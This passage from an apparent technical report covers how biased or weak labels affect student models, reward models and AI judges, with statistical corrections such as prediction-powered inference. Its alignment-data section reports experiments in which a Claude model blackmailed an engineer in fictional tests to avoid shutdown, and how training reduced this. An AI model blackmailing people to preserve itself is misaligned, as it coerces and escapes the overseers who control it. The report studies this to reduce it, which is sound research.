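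The training method also affects how many errors a student copies. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) reports a speech recognition experiment in which a teacher model transcribed recordings for a student. When the student trained to reproduce the transcripts, it copied nearly 100% of the wrong words, however many there were. With reinforcement learning, the student wrote several transcripts and received rewards based on the teacher's version. It copied fewer errors because its own attempts seldom contained the teacher's particular mistakes, so training seldom rewarded them. Reinforcement learning after ordinary training helped much less, since by then the student's attempts varied little.

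This protection depends on the student and the teacher making different mistakes. If both tend to mishear a word in the same way, the student's attempts will include the error and earn reward for it.

### More labels from the same supervisor

Burns and colleagues expect that a student fitted to unlimited weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a recovery of zero. Their training runs moved in that direction. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. No example had yet repeated, so the student was learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorizing individual labels, and further labels made it less accurate.

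Stopping training at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 5 points for reward modeling and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. The decline came much sooner when the researchers planted errors on the longest prompts, whereas accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. These curves follow single training runs, so they are weaker evidence about dataset size than separate runs on datasets of different sizes.

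In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyze the effect of dataset size in a simple case where teacher and student are both linear models with $p$ coefficients. The student trains on $m$ inputs labeled by the teacher. Once $m$ reaches $p$, the labels determine every coefficient, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher, errors included. With fewer labels, the student leaves some directions at zero, and it beats the teacher if those directions contained more of the teacher's error than of the truth. If $m$ is very small, the student may also lose too much of the truth.

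The teacher's errors came from random noise in its own training data. But once the teacher is trained, it repeats the same errors throughout its labels, just as a fixed team of 40 annotators repeats its shared bias.

In this theory, when the student has more features than the teacher, whichever is scarcer, labels or student features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student learns. More labels are therefore not always harmful, because when features are scarcer, extra labels only reduce random error. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues as evidence that the decline also occurs in language models. In that study, beyond some point, more teacher-labeled examples drove the student's advantage toward zero, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes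 from a theoretical analysis that students should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

A mismatch between datasets can cancel the student's advantage at any number of labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a population with a majority and a minority group, such as birds photographed against typical and untypical backgrounds. The minority makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the teacher's training data, $\eta_u$ of the examples the teacher labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ of the test. With unlimited teacher labels, and a student that represents the groups quite differently from the teacher, the reduction in error is proportional to

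$$a + D\big[(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2\big].$$

Here $a$ is the gain from filtering out ordinary noise, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are. If the two datasets have the same mix, the second square is zero and the student always gains. If the minority share is 40% for the teacher, 10% for the student and 50% in the test, the bracket is $0.01 - 0.09 = -0.08$, and the student does worse than the teacher whenever $D$ is more than 12.5 times $a$. The number of teacher labels no longer appears in the formula, but the whole expression shrinks as the teacher gets more correct labels of its own.

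Balancing only the student's data can reduce how much the student gains from a teacher trained on imbalanced data. On four image datasets, students gained most when their data had the same imbalance as the teacher's, and gained less as their own data became more balanced. Liu, Dong and Lei improved the results in 67 of 70 cases by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less. When the student's data were balanced and the teacher's were not, part of this improvement came from dropping minority examples, on which the teacher's labels were less reliable.

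None of these methods reveals an error that all the supervisors share, because different truths can produce the same labels. In an example by Li and Cai with two such truths, training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 under one truth and raises it by 1 under the other.

### Kind and amount of alignment data

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared adding more alignment data with changing its content. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several datasets and measured its average rate of misconduct on three such tests.

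| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with responses that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

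Every response in the second row showed the right action, but training on them had little effect. Including the reasons for the action made a large difference with the same amount of data. Nearly tripling this better data also helped, but the advice data worked as well with about 1/28 as many tokens, even though the model never faced a dilemma itself in those conversations. The advice data also gave the best results on a broader set of alignment tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the original tests did not reduce misconduct on separate audits, so a developer who checked only those tests would have overestimated the improvement.

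Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in coverage. Nearly all of the earlier safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests had the model use software tools. In this report's terms, this is selection bias in the prompts. Adding tool descriptions to the chat prompts produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

Training on text that did not demonstrate the tested behavior also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later training, as it did in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

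The datasets differed in several ways, so the results do not show what made the advice data so effective. Anthropic also ran the experiments on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and a low score on these tests does not rule out misconduct elsewhere. A more specific comparison concerns the last step of preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles in view. Without that step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. Sonnet 4 was trained on responses it had written itself, so the improvement did not require a more capable labeler. The rewriting step used information that the first version of the labels lacked, as did the annotators who checked preference pairs for Skywork with search engines.

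## Correcting a large biased dataset with a small trusted sample

Labels that draw on extra information are expensive, so developers rarely have more than a few hundred or a few thousand. An AI judge can produce hundreds of thousands of labels cheaply, but those labels have the judge's biases. Developers can use a small trusted sample to measure these biases and correct for them.

### Prediction-powered inference

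Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Suppose a developer wants to know the share $p$ of a model's answers that are acceptable. The judge scores $N$ answers, with $f = 1$ for a pass and $f = 0$ for a fail. Experts then label $n$ more answers, drawn at random from the same source, with $Y = 1$ for acceptable and $Y = 0$ otherwise, and the judge scores those too. The estimate is

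$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)}_{\text{judge's pass rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(x_j)\big)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

On average, the first term equals $E[f]$ and the second equals $E[Y] - E[f]$. Their sum is $E[Y]$, which is $p$, however bad the judge is. The two terms come from different answers, so they are independent and their variances add:

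$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n}.$$

The difference $Y - f$ is zero when the judge and the experts agree and plus or minus one when they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of answers and the judge's pass rate is too high by $b$, then $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) = d - b^2$. Survey statisticians have long used this method of estimating averages, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

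Suppose the judge passes 62% of 100,000 answers. On 500 audited answers, it disagrees with the experts 20% of the time and its pass rate is 7 points too high. The corrected estimate is 55%, with variance

$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100{,}000} + \frac{0.20 - 0.07^2}{500} \approx 0.000002 + 0.000390.$$

The standard error is therefore 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 trusted labels alone. Almost all of the remaining variance comes from the 500 audited answers. Without the correction, the 7-point bias makes the 100,000 judge scores only as accurate as about 50 trusted labels.

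*PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can give wider intervals than the trusted labels alone when the predictions are poor. In this example, that would happen if the judge disagreed with the experts on more than about 25% of answers. The remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance is about

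$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The minimum is $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, where ρ now stands for the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted labels. In the example, λ is 0.61 and ρ² is 0.36. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Trusted labels | Judge scores | Original method | With the best weight |
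|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| 500 | 10 million | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A hundred times as many judge scores makes no visible difference, while four times as many trusted labels halves the error.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The audited answers must be a random sample of the answers that the judge scores in bulk. If the experts audit only short answers and the judge overrates long ones, the correction will miss that bias.

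The judge must also be independent of the audited labels, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes. Suppose a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it is only 2 points too high on the 500 audited answers but still 7 points too high on the rest. The correction then subtracts 2 points instead of 7, so the estimate is 60% instead of 55%. An audit of new answers would reveal the error.

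Even a valid correction fixes only the quantity it was calculated for. Five hundred trusted labels can correct the overall pass rate, but if they cover 50 topics equally, each topic has only 10. The correction for a single topic then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A reward model scores individual answers, so correcting its training data requires knowing where the judge is biased as well as the average size of the bias.

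### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate for yes-or-no scores if the audited answers are a simple random sample and the method treats the judge as a black box. However many answers the judge scores, it can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. In the example, this factor is 1.55, so 500 trusted labels with the judge are worth at most about 776 without it.

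Dorner and colleagues then considered a judge that is no better than the model it grades, as often happens when a new leading model comes out. If the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Using the judge can then reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes five mistakes in grading it. In the best case, the judge fails all five wrong answers and also five correct ones. Only half of its fails are then right, and ρ² is 0.47, which gives a factor of 1.9. The judge grades 95% of the answers correctly, but it is not much help in finding the few that are wrong.

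The factor-of-two limit does not apply in the main example because the judge, with 80% agreement, is better than the model it grades, which has a 55% pass rate. For a judge that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1, the limit is $2/\varepsilon$. That limit is 4.5 here, but the actual correlation gives a factor of only 1.55.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the best possible factor with yes-or-no scores stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 for one model that was 5% less accurate than its judge. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it still applies to better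 judges if the models they grade improve just as much. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Later work mostly refines this result. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, study comparisons between two systems and test the method on six sets of machine translations. The share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. An automatic score that is consistently higher for the worse system also saves labels, because the best λ is then negative. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines the cost of finding the best few candidates. Correcting a cheap judge was usually better value than paying for a leading one, although the leading judge was worth its price for finding the last few candidates.

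High agreement alone does not make a judge useful. If 95% of answers are acceptable and a judge passes a random 95% of all answers, it agrees with the truth about 90% of the time and has no bias, but its scores contain no information about which answers are good.

A judge's uncorrected scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. A scores 95% and B scores 85% when graded against the judge's answers, because B contradicts the judge more often. Their true scores are 85% for A and 95% for B. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge answers correctly.

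### Combining datasets of unequal quality

Prediction-powered inference requires judge scores and trusted labels for the same answers. If a developer instead has two datasets that don't overlap, such as a large set of user ratings and a careful survey of different users, Meng advises giving the small, high-quality dataset far more weight than it would get based on size alone.

Let $V$ be the variance of the estimate from the trusted sample, and $M$ the mean squared error of the estimate from the large dataset, including its squared bias. If the trusted sample gets weight $w$, the combined mean squared error is $w^2V + (1-w)^2M$, which is smallest at

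$$w = \frac{M}{V + M}.$$

With 500 trusted labels and a dataset of 100,000 labels whose estimate is 7 points too high, $V$ is 0.000495 and $M$ is 0.0049. The trusted sample should get 91% of the weight, although it has 0.5% of the labels. Each trusted label therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The combined estimate is 55.6%, compared with 62.0% if every label counts equally. If the large dataset grows to 10 million labels, the best weight is still 91%, because nearly all of $M$ is squared bias.

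This calculation assumes that the developer knows the size of the bias. The gap between the two estimates roughly indicates that size, but here the gap has a standard error of 2.2 points. The combined estimate also has a larger typical error than the estimate from prediction-powered inference (2.1 points compared with 1.8) because it does not compare the two kinds of label on the same answers.

### Carrying a correction over to another model

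A judge's bias usually depends on the model it grades. In the main example, the judge passes 88% of acceptable answers and 30% of unacceptable ones. If it keeps these rates for a better model with 80% acceptable answers, it will pass 77% of that model's answers. Its pass rate, which was 7 points too high for the original model, is now 3.5 points too low. A developer who still subtracted 7 points would report about 70% instead of 80%.

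*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $u$ into the estimate instead. If the judge passes a share $q$ of answers, then $q = tp + u(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{q - u}{t - u}.$$

With $t$ and $u$ from the old audit, this formula gives the correct 80% for the better model, but only if the rates stay the same. If the better model's mistakes are harder to spot and the judge passes half of them, the formula gives 87%. The paper allows the rates to differ between types of answers, which helps if a developer has audited each type.

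*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows how checking only the overall rate can mislead. A model called Zephyr labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the same share as in the trusted labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors happened to cancel. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets as hate speech in a collection where only 10% were hateful. Kotte therefore recommends using a trusted sample to check both error rates.

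### Modeling the rater's bias

Another approach tries to correct the labels before they train a reward model. In a common version of the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(\beta[r(y)-r(y')])$. Here β is the rater's "rationality", meaning how reliably they choose the answer with the higher reward. Most projects use one β for all comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value,

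$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $D$ is an AI model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The constants $k$ and θ determine how sharply suspicion reduces β.

Lowering β for a whole group of comparisons would not remove their bias. Suppose raters prefer a biased answer to a sound one 75% of the time. The fitted reward gap in favor of the biased answer is then $(\log 3)/\beta$, which grows as β falls. A lower β represents less reliable raters, so it takes a larger reward gap to produce the same 75% preference.

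Horter and colleagues avoid this problem because $D$ depends on which answer the rater chose. If biased choices get $\beta_1$ and sound ones get $\beta_2$, the slope of the loss at a reward gap of zero favors the sound answer when

$$0.25\,\beta_2 > 0.75\,\beta_1,$$

so $\beta_2$ must be more than three times $\beta_1$. The detector therefore has to recognize which answer is biased, and its judgment then outweighs the raters' majority.

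The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger errors such as the sunk cost fallacy. They built the labels so that the biased answer usually won by three to one, and they report that the corrected models chose the unbiased answer more often without losing general ability. They also needed trusted information, using a validation set with known correct answers to choose $k$ and θ, and 20 annotated examples of each bias to find cases where the detector's judgment pointed the wrong way. Real raters may have biases that are harder to define than these textbook errors, and the detector may share them.

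### Finding biased labels with influence functions

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, search for individual labels that make a reward model worse. An influence function estimates how a small increase in the weight of one training pair would change the model's loss on a trusted validation set. For training pair $i$ with loss $\ell_i$, it is

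$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

Extra weight on the pair would move the model's parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$, where $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The dot product of this vector and the gradient of the validation loss is $I_i$. If $I_i$ is positive, extra weight on the pair would increase the validation loss, so the pair's label is suspect.

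To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favor longer answers in one experiment and 4.2% to favor sycophantic answers in another. Influence functions detected the reversed labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did. The researchers also had people review 100 original HH labels that the method had flagged, and the reviewers judged 47 wrong. Reversing all 100 might have made the other 53 wrong, so flagged labels need to be checked before they are changed.

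The results depend on the validation set, which defines bias for this method much as RM-Bench did for patterning. The set had 2,629 pairs for length and 171 for sycophancy. The length pairs were all ones in which a concise, helpful answer had won. Using them can reveal a preference for length, but the method may also flag pairs in which the longer answer was better. If the validation labels favor long answers too, the method will treat labels that correctly prefer a short answer as harmful.

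### Knowing where the labels are biased

Developers may need to know only where the feedback is unreliable. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) argues that a "calibration oracle", which flags the affected prompts without giving correct answers, is enough. In his model, feedback is uninformative on most prompts and biased on a fraction α. On the biased prompts, the better answer is A in one possible world and B in the other, and the learner has to find out which world it is in.

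In Gaikwad's setup, raters choose the better answer with probability $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$ in both worlds. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.05$ to compare this feedback rule with a bias that always favors A, for example because A is longer.

| Kind of bias | Raters choose A if A is better | Raters choose A if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Against the better answer | 45% | 55% |
| Toward A | 55% | 55% |

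In the first row, the two worlds produce different labels, so a learner with enough labels on flagged prompts can tell them apart. But the learner also has to know that these labels are reversed. Gaikwad's proof sketch treats the answer that raters choose more often as the better one. That is wrong under this rule, where the learner would have to choose the less popular answer.

In the second row, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds. A flag then marks the labels as unreliable, but neither the flag nor more labels can show which answer is better. The biases toward length, confidence and agreement in earlier sections are closer to this case, because raters favor answers with these features whether or not those answers are better.

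The theorem is also weaker than the claim in Gaikwad's abstract that a learner without the oracle needs exponentially many samples. The proof shows that after $n$ labels, the expected loss is at least about $\frac{\gamma}{4}e^{-8n\alpha\epsilon^2}$, where γ is the loss from choosing the wrong answer. This bound falls exponentially as $n$ grows, so it does not imply that the learner needs exponentially many labels. If α is 1% and ε is 0.05, the bound implies that reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes at least about 16,000 labels. With the oracle, about 920 labels on flagged prompts are enough, provided that the labels distinguish the worlds and the learner knows how to interpret them. Finding that many flagged prompts requires searching about 92,000 prompts.

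A flag is most useful for deciding which answers should get trusted labels. Suppose a judge errs only on a known tenth of answers, which are flagged, and wrongly passes 70% of that tenth. Its overall pass rate is then 7 points too high. If experts audit 500 answers chosen at random from the full set, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If they audit 500 from the flagged tenth, the standard error is 0.2 points. Random audits would need about 31 times as many trusted labels to be as precise. But the flag must cover all the errors, because nobody audits the unflagged answers. Gaikwad suggests flagging prompts on which two preference models disagree, but this would miss any bias the models share. He also relies on adjudicated comparisons, which are in effect trusted labels, to estimate how strong the bias is.

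### When the experts share the bias

All these corrections move an estimate toward the trusted labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose only 52% of the answers in the main example are acceptable, but the experts pass 55% because they miss a subtle error that the judge also misses. The audit shows no disagreement on those answers, so the corrected estimate approaches 55%. With 25,000 expert labels instead of 500, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 3 points too high.

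Some trusted labels are less independent than the name implies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the test set for judging code quality had 54 items. Experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. A judge that agrees closely with the model's labels could be accurate or could be making the same mistakes as the model.

The best trusted labels come from a process that does not depend on the impressions that biased the large dataset. Running a program can show that it fails even if every expert thought it looked correct, and researchers can check a forecast against what later happened. When researchers plant a flaw in one version of a response, they know which version is worse before anyone judges it. These methods work best for factual and technical questions. For advice about a family conflict, a follow-up months later may reveal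 harm that a first impression missed, but the result still depends on what the person considers a good outcome.

Where no such check exists, a developer can compare experts who have different backgrounds or work under different conditions. If two groups label random samples of the same answers and their pass rates differ by 6 points, more than chance would explain, at least one group's rate must be off by 3 points or more. If the groups agree, they may both be right or share a bias that neither can detect.
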